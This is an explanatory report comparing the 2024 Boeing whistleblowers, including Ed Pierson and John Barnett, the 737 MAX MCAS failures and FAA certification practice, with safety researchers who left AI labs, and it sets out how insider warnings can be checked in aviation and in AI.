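# The Boeing Whistleblowers of 2024 and the Departures from AI Labs

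## How aircraft and AI models are checked, and what happened in 2024

In 2024 several current and former Boeing employees warned regulators, Congress and the press that the company was building the 737 MAX and the 787 Dreamliner carelessly. During the same months safety researchers left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and some of them publicly asked for a "right to warn" about dangers inside AI companies. Nothing suggests that either set of events caused the other. They are comparable because both groups knew things about a product that outsiders could not easily see, and both worked under race pressure, which is pressure to move faster because a competitor may take the customers, the investment or the lead.

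A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, to Congress or to the public. The term "insider warning" is broader and covers any warning of danger from someone who works or worked at the company, including a public resignation that alleges no broken law. Whether anyone can tell if such a warning is right depends a good deal on what it can be checked against, which is very different in aviation and AI.

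### What the FAA approves

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the US regulator that oversees aircraft factories. It approves an aircraft's design, the process for manufacturing it and then each individual aircraft, as Larcker and Tayan explain in *Boeing 737 MAX*.

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which covers every aircraft of that model. When a manufacturer modifies an older model, the FAA can amend the existing certificate. The FAA says this usually takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new type. Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017.

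Production approval allows the company to build aircraft to that design. To hold it, a manufacturer needs a written quality system with 15 elements, which the FAA's *Production Under 14 CFR Part 21, Subparts F, G, K, and O* (2015) describes. They include supplier control, inspection, storage, record-keeping and the handling of defective parts. Most of the Boeing allegations of 2024 concern this system.

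### One part's path to the wing

Suppose a supplier makes a metal wing fitting for the 737 MAX and sends it to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Checks should start long before the fitting arrives. When a supplier makes a new part, it measures one from the first production run against the design requirements, a check called a first article inspection. If any measurement fails, the supplier has to correct its process and inspect again until it has shown that the process can produce good parts.

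That step did not always happen. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes a supplier of 787 fuselage sections that carried out its first such inspection on the 534th section it made. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had realized that only one of the aircraft's seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection on record.

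When the fitting reaches Renton, Boeing should confirm that it meets the purchase order and keep a record of the check. Under the FAA's guidance, Boeing cannot pass responsibility for the part to a supplier. From then on, anyone who handles the fitting should be able to find out whether it has passed inspection, even while it is in storage.

Suppose an inspector finds a bolt hole slightly out of place in a fitting. The fitting is a nonconforming part because it does not match its approved design. The factory must track it, then repair, approve or scrap it. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), Boeing workers mark such parts with a red tag or red paint and lock them in a secure area of the factory. A nonconformance report records the defect.

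A material review board then decides whether to rework the fitting, accept it with the misplaced hole, or scrap it. If the board accepts it, the reviewers have to judge whether this makes a minor or a major change to the approved design, because a major change needs the FAA's approval. If the board scraps it, the factory has to make it unusable so that nobody short of parts can install it on an aircraft.

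A fitting with one faulty hole may well be strong enough, but nobody knows until an engineer has examined it. If the fitting disappears from the locked area, no engineer ever will. Inspectors worry about a "lost" part because it may have been installed in a wing rather than thrown away.

Once the board clears the fitting, a mechanic installs it. A quality inspector, someone other than that mechanic, then checks the finished work and signs for it. Quality staff call this the "second set of eyes".

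People disagree about how much of this checking a factory needs and who should do it. Boeing argued in 2019 that automated tools had become accurate enough to make many inspections unnecessary, and that mechanics who verified their own work would lose no time waiting for an inspector. The FAA had already objected, in November 2017, to replacing inspections with "verifications" that relied on data instead of a direct look at the aircraft. However, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) quotes an FAA manager who recalled telling Boeing that "we don't care who inspects, we just want it inspected". The manager added that the people who took over the inspections were less skilled than their predecessors. The FAA also acknowledged to the subcommittee that production workers who inspect their own work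 appear to have an inherent conflict of interest.

### Delegated certification

In the last stage of production, the finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. An inspector, who may be a Boeing employee, has to examine the aircraft, review its paperwork and confirm that it is safe to operate.

Under delegated certification, formally Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), Boeing employees in a separate unit of the company perform certification work on behalf of the FAA. They can inspect aircraft, issue certificates, and make engineering determinations about parts that do not meet the approved design, so they might also assess the fitting with the misplaced hole. Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* explains that the unit may review the design data and assemble the case for approving a new aircraft type, but only the FAA can issue the type certificate.

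The FAA has delegated work of this kind since the 1920s. It defends the practice as a way to expand the technical expertise available to it, and rejects the common charge that manufacturers certify themselves. One worry is that Boeing pays the people who represent the regulator. Since September 2022, FAA policy has required companies to investigate any interference with these employees and report the results. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the policy was weakly enforced. It reported that Boeing did not supply enough detail about alleged pressure, and that FAA managers asked to expand the Boeing unit's functions without knowing that such pressure was being investigated.

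Delegated certification is not to blame for everything that went wrong in 2024, though. The FAA had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. Its own staff therefore certified the new 737 MAX 9 that lost a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) in January 2024. Boeing regained part of the power on September 29, 2025, when it and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). It regained the rest on July 20, 2026, after the FAA compared eight months of results and found that production quality was similar whether the agency or Boeing had issued the certificates (FAA, 2026).

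FAA inspectors see only a sample of the work. The DOT Office of Inspector General counted more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three fiscal years, while final assembly of the 737 and 787 alone involves more than 6,800 processes. Inspectors rarely came outside the Monday-to-Friday first shift. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations learned that the FAA typically gave Boeing one or two weeks' notice of a routine audit. Boeing's own workers saw the rest of the work, so an insider's warning can matter even in a heavily regulated industry.

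### The two 737 MAX crashes

By 2024 Boeing's critics could already point to two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after takeoff on March 10, 2019, killing another 157, for a total of 346. In both accidents, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings. Boeing had developed the aircraft in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Regulators grounded it worldwide for 20 months, until November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* (2024). The 737 MAX returned to service after Boeing modified the software, and Chen (2025) notes in *Boeing* that it had flown thousands of safe flights by the time the door plug blew out.

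### How an AI lab checks a model

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. Some of their safety researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, for example by measuring how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Others look for ways around a model's safeguards before the public finds them. Alignment researchers work on training methods that make a model act as its developers intend, and some focus on future systems whose work people may no longer be able to check without help.

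In 2024 no US regulator had to approve an AI model before its release. An executive order of October 2023 only required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The labs wrote their own rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents called for stronger safeguards if tests showed signs of dangerous capabilities, but each company set its own thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them.

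Engineers train an AI model and then test it to find out what it can do. They don't build it from parts that each have an approved drawing, so an AI lab has no equivalent of the aircraft fitting with the misplaced hole. In 2024, a researcher who thought a release was unsafe could perhaps point to a test result or a broken promise, but had no approved design to compare the model with and no federal inspector to call.

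### Three kinds of insider warning

Reporting a broken rule, disputing a judgment of risk and resigning in public are better treated as separate kinds of whistleblowing, because each needs different evidence.

A worker who says that scrapped parts left the locked area and ended up on the assembly line is reporting a broken rule. An investigator can check the claim by counting the parts and pulling the records. An allegation is substantiated when someone with access to the evidence confirms all or part of it. This doesn't establish how dangerous the violation was, because a part with a missing form may be defective or perfectly good.

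Disputes about judgments of risk are harder to resolve. Two engineers can agree on the width of a gap in a fuselage to a thousandth of an inch but disagree about how it will affect the aircraft after decades of flying. An investigator cannot determine who is right from records alone and needs tests, analysis and sometimes a long wait. Many warnings from AI researchers are extreme cases of such judgments, because they concern systems that nobody has built yet.

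A person who resigns in public gives up a job, often a very well-paid one, and says why, but may not be reporting a broken rule or a technical finding. The sacrifice is some evidence that the person is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Confidentiality duties may prevent them from releasing supporting documents, and a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, can even stop them from explaining why they left.

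One person may do all of these things over a few years, and their legal position changes as they do. AIR21, the US law passed in 2000 that forbids retaliation against aviation workers who report safety concerns, does not protect a researcher who leaves an AI lab because of a forecast.

### January to September 2024

The Boeing dates below come mainly from Chen, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and FAA announcements.

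| Date (2024) | Boeing | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | A door plug blows out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight | |
| January 6 | The FAA grounds 737 MAX 9 aircraft in the US | |
| January 8 | The FAA begins a six-week special audit of 737 MAX production | |
| January 24 | The FAA halts any increase in 737 MAX production | |
| February | | William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigns from OpenAI |
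| February 26 | An expert panel publishes its report on Boeing's safety culture and delegated certification | |
| February 28 | The FAA gives Boeing 90 days to produce a quality plan | |
| March 8 | | OpenAI returns chief executive Sam Altman to its board after an outside inquiry |
| March 9 | John Barnett, a former 787 quality manager, dies by suicide during depositions in his retaliation case | |
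| March 19 | The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opens an inquiry into Boeing | |
| March 25 | Chief executive David Calhoun says he will step down by the end of the year | |
| April | | Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, leaves OpenAI |
| April 17 | Boeing engineer Sam Salehpour testifies in the Senate | |
| May 14 | The Justice Department tells a court that Boeing broke its 2021 settlement over the 737 MAX | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announces his departure |
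| May 17 | | Jan Leike, who led safety research with Sutskever, explains his resignation; Vox reports on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements |
| May 30 | Boeing submits its quality plan to the FAA | |
| June 4 | | Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the Right to Warn letter |
| June 11 | Sam Mohawk, a 737 quality investigator, files a federal complaint | |
| June 18 | Calhoun testifies in the Senate | |
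| July | Boeing agrees to plead guilty to conspiracy to defraud the US government | The Washington Post reports a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employee agreements |
| August 29 | | The US AI Safety Institute announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release |
| September 5 | The FAA says it agrees with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations | |
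| September 13 | Boeing's machinists go on strike | |
| September 17 | | Saunders and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner testify in the Senate |
| September 25 | FAA Administrator Michael Whitaker testifies in the Senate | Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announces her departure |
| September 29 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill with whistleblower protections |

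## Warnings inside the 737 MAX program before and after the crashes

Boeing engineers questioned parts of the 737 MAX's design years before the first crash, and in the summer of 2018 a factory manager asked the company to stop the assembly line. The fullest account of these warnings is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Boeing disputes some of the report's conclusions, but much of the evidence comes from its own emails and test documents.

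### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing did not plan to follow, and in January 2011 James Albaugh, head of its commercial aircraft division, told employees that the right answer was probably a completely new small aircraft toward the end of the decade. He said customers had a hard time understanding why an old model with new engines made sense.

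That spring the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive. American, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 from Airbus and committed to buying 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing announced the 737 MAX on August 30, 2011, seven months after Albaugh had argued against the idea. One industry analyst estimated that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with around $10 billion for a new aircraft.

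Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In December 2011, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the penalty could have reached nearly $400 million. A new safety feature could therefore cost Boeing far more than its parts if it led the FAA to require simulator training.

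Managers put clocks in the conference room where they reviewed the 737 MAX program. The clocks counted down to an aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called them an "excitement generator", but acknowledged that they also reminded people of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics to save money.

### How MCAS could push the nose down

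The 737 is a 1960s design that sits close to the ground. The MAX's larger engines did not fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled. When the nose was already pointing steeply upward, adding thrust tended to push it up further, which could cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilot's controls also went slack during a test turn in which the FAA requires a smooth feel.

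Boeing considered fixing the problem with small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not do enough, so it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS relies on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose to measure this angle, but the original MCAS used only one at a time.

In both crashes, events went roughly like this:

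1. The sensor supplying MCAS wrongly indicated that the angle of attack was dangerously high.
2. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, and this forced the nose down.
3. The pilots fought to bring the nose back up.
4. The sensor reading was still wrong, so MCAS activated again.

MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Pilots could stop this with two switches that cut electrical power to the motor that moved the stabilizer. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next day's crew didn't know about them.

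In March 2016, during development, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Boeing did not then reanalyze the effects of possible failures. Teal later told the committee's staff that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

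The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had described MCAS to regulators and customers over many years, by name and as a new system. The committee's staff agreed that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, but concluded that the company had played it down and withheld the facts that made it look dangerous.

Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasizing a new function might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing authorized representative, who acted for the FAA under delegated certification, agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that this person told the agency.

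A simulator test from November 2012 is probably more damning. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it. Boeing replied that no rule had required it to share the documents.

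Hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the MAX's pilot manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing's dealings with the FAA over MCAS later led to a criminal case.

Boeing also delivered aircraft with an inoperative cockpit alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet, but decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The alert was part of the approved design, and the FAA's acting administrator confirmed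 in 2019 that Boeing had to deliver it in working order, even though safety rules alone would not have required it.

### Questions that stayed inside the company

Some Boeing employees had noticed the weaknesses in MCAS. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether it was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight the system and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim" (with the stabilizer badly out of position), which is roughly what happened to both crews.

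These emails were technical questions between colleagues, and nobody seems to have threatened to resign or demanded that Boeing stop work, so it's easy to make too much of them in hindsight. The authorized representatives did not tell the FAA about their concerns, though no regulation specifically required them to.

A November 2016 Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, may help explain why. More than 520 people in Boeing's delegated certification unit took part. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had experienced it more than once. Arguably more worrying, 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role.

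The survey measured employees' perceptions, so it can't show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. When members of Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the 39 percent, he replied that 97 percent of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. This doesn't really answer the question, since a person can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to. Muilenburg acknowledged that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but insisted that it never took priority over safety.

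### Curtis Ewbank's complaint

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, filed an internal complaint in 2019 about safety features that the company had rejected for the MAX. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee discusses the complaint without naming Ewbank and focuses on a feature called synthetic airspeed.

An aircraft normally calculates its speed from air pressure, measured partly through small tubes on the nose. If one of these fails, pilots may lose a reliable speed reading. Synthetic airspeed is a backup estimate calculated from other data, including satellite positioning, wind and the angle of attack. Boeing had already put it on the 787. Because the calculation uses the angle of attack, losing the estimate can also alert pilots to a bad angle-of-attack sensor.

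According to the complaint, engineers raised synthetic airspeed with managers three times, and managers rejected it because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training. Boeing documents support much of this. In a February 2013 email, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard would "likely jeopardize" the goal of avoiding simulator training. In March 2014, an internal Boeing document recommended it for the 737 MAX anyway, as one of eight changes meant to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft. Leverkuhn said he hadn't heard of the proposal until newspapers reported on it, but acknowledged that the program sometimes turned down changes because of cost or schedule.

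Other parts of Ewbank's account rest on his word. In a June 2020 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, he recalled a manager saying in 2015 that "people have to die before Boeing will change things". In his complaint, he also described a strong fear of retaliation for criticizing the company.

Nobody knows whether synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. The House committee's staff thought it might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, but noted that the Ethiopian Airlines pilots had correctly diagnosed the failure without it. Even so, Ewbank seems to have been right that Boeing passed over a useful safety feature for commercial reasons.

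### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson, a retired Navy captain and senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, was worried about how Boeing was building the MAX. He had no role in the aircraft's design and didn't know about the problems with MCAS.

In the first half of 2018 suppliers were delivering parts late while Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Pierson described the results in his testimony to the House committee, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019):

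| Measure at the Renton factory | What Pierson reported for 2018 |
|---|---|
| Jobs behind schedule | More than ten times the normal number |
| Aircraft leaving the factory on time | Often below 10 percent |
| Planned overtime | More than double |
| Quality issues | Up by more than 30 percent |
| Nonconformance reports | Growing rapidly |

Workers were also doing jobs out of order because parts arrived late. Pierson worried that tired people doing jobs at the wrong time and place would miss inspections or leave paperwork incomplete.

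On June 9, 2018, Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. Thirty-eight unfinished aircraft were parked outside the factory. Pierson recommended shutting down the line so that workers could finish them safely, and wrote that for the first time he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but did not address the recommendation to shut down the line.

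They met on July 18. Pierson recalled telling Campbell that the military had shut down operations over less serious safety problems. By his account, Campbell replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Only Pierson's account is public. Campbell promised to check the overtime figures and have engineers look for quality risks, and Pierson recorded the promises in an email the next day. Campbell replied that he was already taking action but listed no specific measures. Pierson retired early on August 1.

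Independent reporting supports his description of the factory. Renton was about 26,600 jobs behind schedule on August 30 and about 31,000 behind a week later, according to The Seattle Times. When some work groups asked about pausing the line to catch up, managers told them this was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's stock price.

After the Lion Air crash, Pierson renewed his warnings, writing to Muilenburg in December 2018 and speaking to Boeing's lawyers the following month. One of the lawyers wrote in February 2019 that the company's data showed no sign of hidden quality or safety problems. Pierson then wrote to the whole board of directors, including David Calhoun, who became chief executive the following year. The board had not replied when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed less than three weeks later, and Pierson says it never replied.

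Muilenburg told Congress that Pierson had raised "some good concerns" and that Boeing had added quality checks at the factory, but he confirmed that it had not reduced the production rate in response. Boeing reduced the rate only in April 2019, after the second crash. It stopped the line in January 2020, about 18 months after Pierson had asked it to, because it had some 400 grounded aircraft in storage.

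### Did factory conditions contribute to the crashes?

Pierson suspected that the trouble at the Renton factory had contributed to the crashes, and pointed out that Boeing had built both aircraft there in 2018. He argued that because MCAS had responded to bad data from angle-of-attack sensors, investigators should find out why sensors on such new aircraft had failed.

Boeing told HeraldNet that this suggestion was "completely unfounded" and that none of the authorities investigating the accidents had found that production conditions contributed. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash did not list production problems among the many contributing factors, according to Engineering News' *Retired Boeing manager will testify on 737 Max production fears*. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, though very sympathetic to Pierson, found no evidence that the production issues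 he had identified contributed to either crash.

Pierson's case is weaker because the sensor that triggered MCAS on the fatal Lion Air flight had not come with the aircraft. A mechanic had installed it shortly before as a replacement, after a Florida repair company rebuilt it. The FAA later revoked that company's certificate. But Pierson says Boeing tested the sensor it replaced and found it faulty. It is reasonable to ask why that earlier sensor failed so soon, even if the answer wouldn't explain the crash.

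Investigators still disagree about the Ethiopian Airlines case. In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed the false readings on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) rejected this as unsupported by the evidence and concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor.

Pierson also counted 13 other safety incidents on MAX aircraft only weeks or months old. Together with the two crashes, these came to about 4 percent of the aircraft delivered. He acknowledged that he couldn't compare this figure with those for other models, so we can't tell from it whether the MAX was unusual.

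US authorities were slow to look into Pierson's concerns. In August 2019 the NTSB told him that they fell outside its role in the investigations. The FAA treated a letter from his lawyers as a hotline report, and interviewed him only after members of both parties pressed it to at the December 2019 hearing. By March 2020 it had also spoken to more than a dozen employees at Renton. The link he drew between the factory and the crashes remains unproven, but the failure of early investigations to find one is weaker evidence against it than Boeing implied in its reply.

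### Dissent at the FAA and the Senate report of 2021

Before the MAX entered service, FAA managers overruled some of the agency's own engineers about the safety of its rudder cable. If a jet engine breaks apart, fragments can cut through the aircraft, and FAA rules require manufacturers to minimize the danger. The engineers believed that the MAX left the cable too exposed. In January 2017 an expert panel agreed with them, and an oversight board backed the panel, but the managers accepted the design anyway. The House committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended against accepting it. Managers have the right to overrule their specialists, and neither crash involved this hazard, so the crashes are not evidence for either side.

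Complaints of this kind were central to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*, which Democratic staff published in December 2021. It drew on seven whistleblowers. The Hill's *Senate whistleblower report alleges oversight problems with aerospace industry safety* lists them as three current or former FAA engineers, two current or former Boeing engineers, a former Boeing senior manager and a former engineer at the engine maker GE Aviation.

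The Senate staff concluded that the FAA's oversight of certification "has eroded" as it handed more of its authority to Boeing and other companies, Shepardson reported for Reuters. They also described "undue pressure on line engineers and production staff", according to the trade site AirInsight, and found that the FAA was often short of staff and sometimes lacked the expertise to certify complex systems. These findings fit those of the House committee a year earlier. But the Senate report consisted partly of allegations, which the Senate committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, asked the FAA to review.

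According to FLYING's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*, Boeing responded that it encouraged employees to speak up and protected them from retaliation. The FAA said it took all whistleblower allegations seriously.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which reformed how the FAA certifies new aircraft. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Releases Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Cantwell credited the whistleblowers with "invaluable insight" in drafting the act. Pierson was among those who had spoken to the committee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Senate Whistleblower Report Details Aviation Safety Concerns*. He returned to Congress to testify in April 2024.

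## John Barnett and the missing parts at the 787 factory

Ed Pierson had feared that overworked people at the 737 factory would leave their paperwork incomplete. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, made the more specific accusation that defective parts had disappeared there and that his managers wanted to close the records without finding out where the parts had gone. In 2017 the FAA confirmed that at least 53 parts were missing. In 2024 Barnett died partway through giving testimony against Boeing, and news of his death reached many people who had never heard of the missing parts.

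### Quality manager in Charleston

Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years. He started in Everett, Washington, where he was an electrician, an inspector, an auditor and then a manager. In November 2010 he moved to Charleston, where Boeing was still finishing the factory and most of the workers were new. Part of his job was to work out what training the inspectors needed, as Tully describes in *The Boeing whistleblower testified for 12 hours before his suicide* (2024).

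Barnett testified that in Everett one inspector covered nine mechanics, and even that made for a busy day. In Charleston, he said, he sometimes saw one inspector trying to cover 50 to 100 mechanics on two aircraft. The Charleston figures seem to describe the worst days rather than a normal shift. He also said that production staff, who called each job a "bean", pressed inspectors to sign for unfinished work. He said one manager asked him to approve a job that night and let the manager finish it the next day.

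Barnett also objected to a program that let Charleston mechanics approve their own work, part of a wider Boeing effort to remove inspections. But many of his disputes with managers were about writing things down. Barnett's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in May 2021 in his retaliation case, quotes a 2014 improvement plan that told him to "stop using e-mail to argue or stress a point or quality requirement". The complaint also says that a month after he reported his manager to Boeing's ethics office, his performance score fell to 15, below the satisfactory level of 18.

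His managers also wanted him to get better at working in "gray areas", which he took as an instruction to break the rules. Boeing's lawyers later produced a review that asked him to work in gray areas "while maintaining compliance or intent of the procedure". This wording helps Boeing, although "or intent" arguably leaves room to depart from what a procedure requires. Other emails described him as technically excellent but poor with people.

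### Titanium slivers

In August 2014 Barnett discovered that the fasteners holding down the 787's floorboards shed slivers of titanium up to three inches long. The slivers fell onto wiring and electronics, where he feared they could cause a short circuit. He wanted workers to take out the floorboards and clean underneath. He said his manager refused because of the cost and took him off the problem.

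Barnett was right about the slivers. Tully reports that the FAA found them in all ten aircraft it inspected. But Boeing said its own investigation had shown that they did not threaten safety, and that it had since changed its process to keep them out of new aircraft. At the deposition, Boeing's lawyers showed Barnett an email in which a manager thanked him for finding "a way forward" on the issue. Barnett replied that the thanks were for speeding up the paperwork and that nobody had acted on his request for a cleanup.

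### Scrap parts, keys and closed records

In February 2015 Barnett's manager moved him off the assembly line to run the locked area for nonconforming parts, where the factory was supposed to keep track of every defective part. Barnett considered the move a humiliating punishment.

Boeing's procedures barred production staff from this area. Barnett said he had the locks changed, but that managers had new keys made and gave some to production staff. He testified that a production lead could "unlock the cage, and take any part they wanted", and that parts soon began disappearing again. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published this testimony in June 2024.

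He also said his team found scrap parts, recognizable by their red paint, on the production line. In his complaint, Barnett said that in September 2016 a manager took a defective part from the scrap bin and gave it to production staff to install, with no rework or paperwork. He said in the complaint that Boeing's own ethics investigators substantiated this.

Barnett's most serious allegation was about the records of lost parts. He said another group had closed the records of almost 200 parts without investigating, and that his boss told him to sign off on about 400 more. He refused, and insisted that Boeing either find the parts or report them to the FAA. He testified that the reply was, "We are not reporting anything to the FAA."

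If someone had installed one of the lost parts, its record might be the only warning that a defective part was flying.

### What the FAA confirmed in 2017

On January 16, 2017, Barnett filed a retaliation complaint under AIR21 with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates such cases. Three days later he sent a safety complaint to the FAA. He went on medical leave that month because of stress and retired on March 1.

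FAA investigators interviewed staff from the secure parts area and reviewed Boeing's procedures and records. Their findings appear in an FAA memo of March 21, 2017, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes. Boeing had begun its own search. It had so far researched 45 records of nonconforming parts and identified 53 parts as lost, with 176 records still to research. The FAA concluded that Charleston staff "did not follow approved quality system processes" for tracking these parts and deciding what to do with them.

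The FAA ordered Boeing to take remedial action, according to the BBC's *Boeing whistleblower raises doubts over 787 oxygen system* (November 2019). Boeing told the BBC that it had "fully resolved" the findings and taken steps to prevent a recurrence.

The FAA had therefore substantiated the core of Barnett's complaint, that Charleston was losing defective parts and breaking its own rules for tracking them. It did not establish that any of the 53 parts had ended up on an aircraft. Boeing did not comment to the BBC on that possibility, and people at the factory insisted it could not happen. Barnett also testified in detail about the keys, the red parts on the line and the order to close records. The FAA's review did not confirm these claims, and the findings the subcommittee quotes don't mention them.

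The FAA found a similar weakness in its 2024 special audit of Boeing. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the audit found no process control over scrap that had left the secure area but had not yet been made unusable. This makes Barnett's account of the scrap bin more believable, but it can't show what happened in Charleston eight years earlier.

### The oxygen bottles

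Barnett's other complaint to the FAA was about the bottles that supply passengers' emergency oxygen masks. In 2016, while decommissioning oxygen systems with minor cosmetic damage, he noticed that some bottles did not discharge. He arranged a test of 300 systems, and 75 failed.

Barnett told the FAA that Boeing had done nothing about the problem. The BBC reported that the FAA could not substantiate this because Boeing had said it was working on it. The FAA's finding concerned Boeing's response and did not establish that the bottles worked. Boeing acknowledged that in 2017 it had identified some bottles from a supplier that were "not deploying properly". It said it had removed them from production and that it tested every passenger oxygen system several times before delivering an aircraft.

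Barnett's complaint went further, claiming that a quarter of the bottles on 787s in service would fail in an emergency. The test doesn't support this because, by his own account, the 300 systems came straight from stock, so they had not been through the checks that Boeing says it performs on installed systems. In FlightGlobal's *Boeing is pushing back against allegations that faulty emergency oxygen systems*, Boeing also said the FAA had confirmed that the bottles were not a "safety-of-flight issue". The FAA itself said only that it investigates whistleblower complaints and acts on those it substantiates.

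### Seven years of litigation

In April 2019, while the retaliation case moved slowly, The New York Times published allegations, including Barnett's, of poor work at the Charleston factory. Brad Zaback, who ran the 787 program, told employees that the newspaper had distorted information and repeated stories that had "long ago been put to rest", according to NBC Boston. The FAA had confirmed two years earlier that parts were missing.

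In 2020 OSHA found no reasonable cause to believe that Boeing had violated the whistleblower law. Barnett took the case to a Labor Department judge. He argued that Boeing had given him poor reviews, removed him from investigations and blocked his transfers until he had to leave. Boeing replied that he had long planned to retire and did so voluntarily.

Some of the evidence was awkward for Boeing. In one internal email, a Charleston manager wrote of Barnett that "most people would give high fives and hugs if he left". The manager also called him technically "one of the best", so the email fits Boeing's view that he was hard to work with about as well as it fits his claim of retaliation. A more damaging allegation in Barnett's complaint is that, after managers in another Charleston division had chosen him for a job, one of them learned that "John Barnett is not going anywhere".

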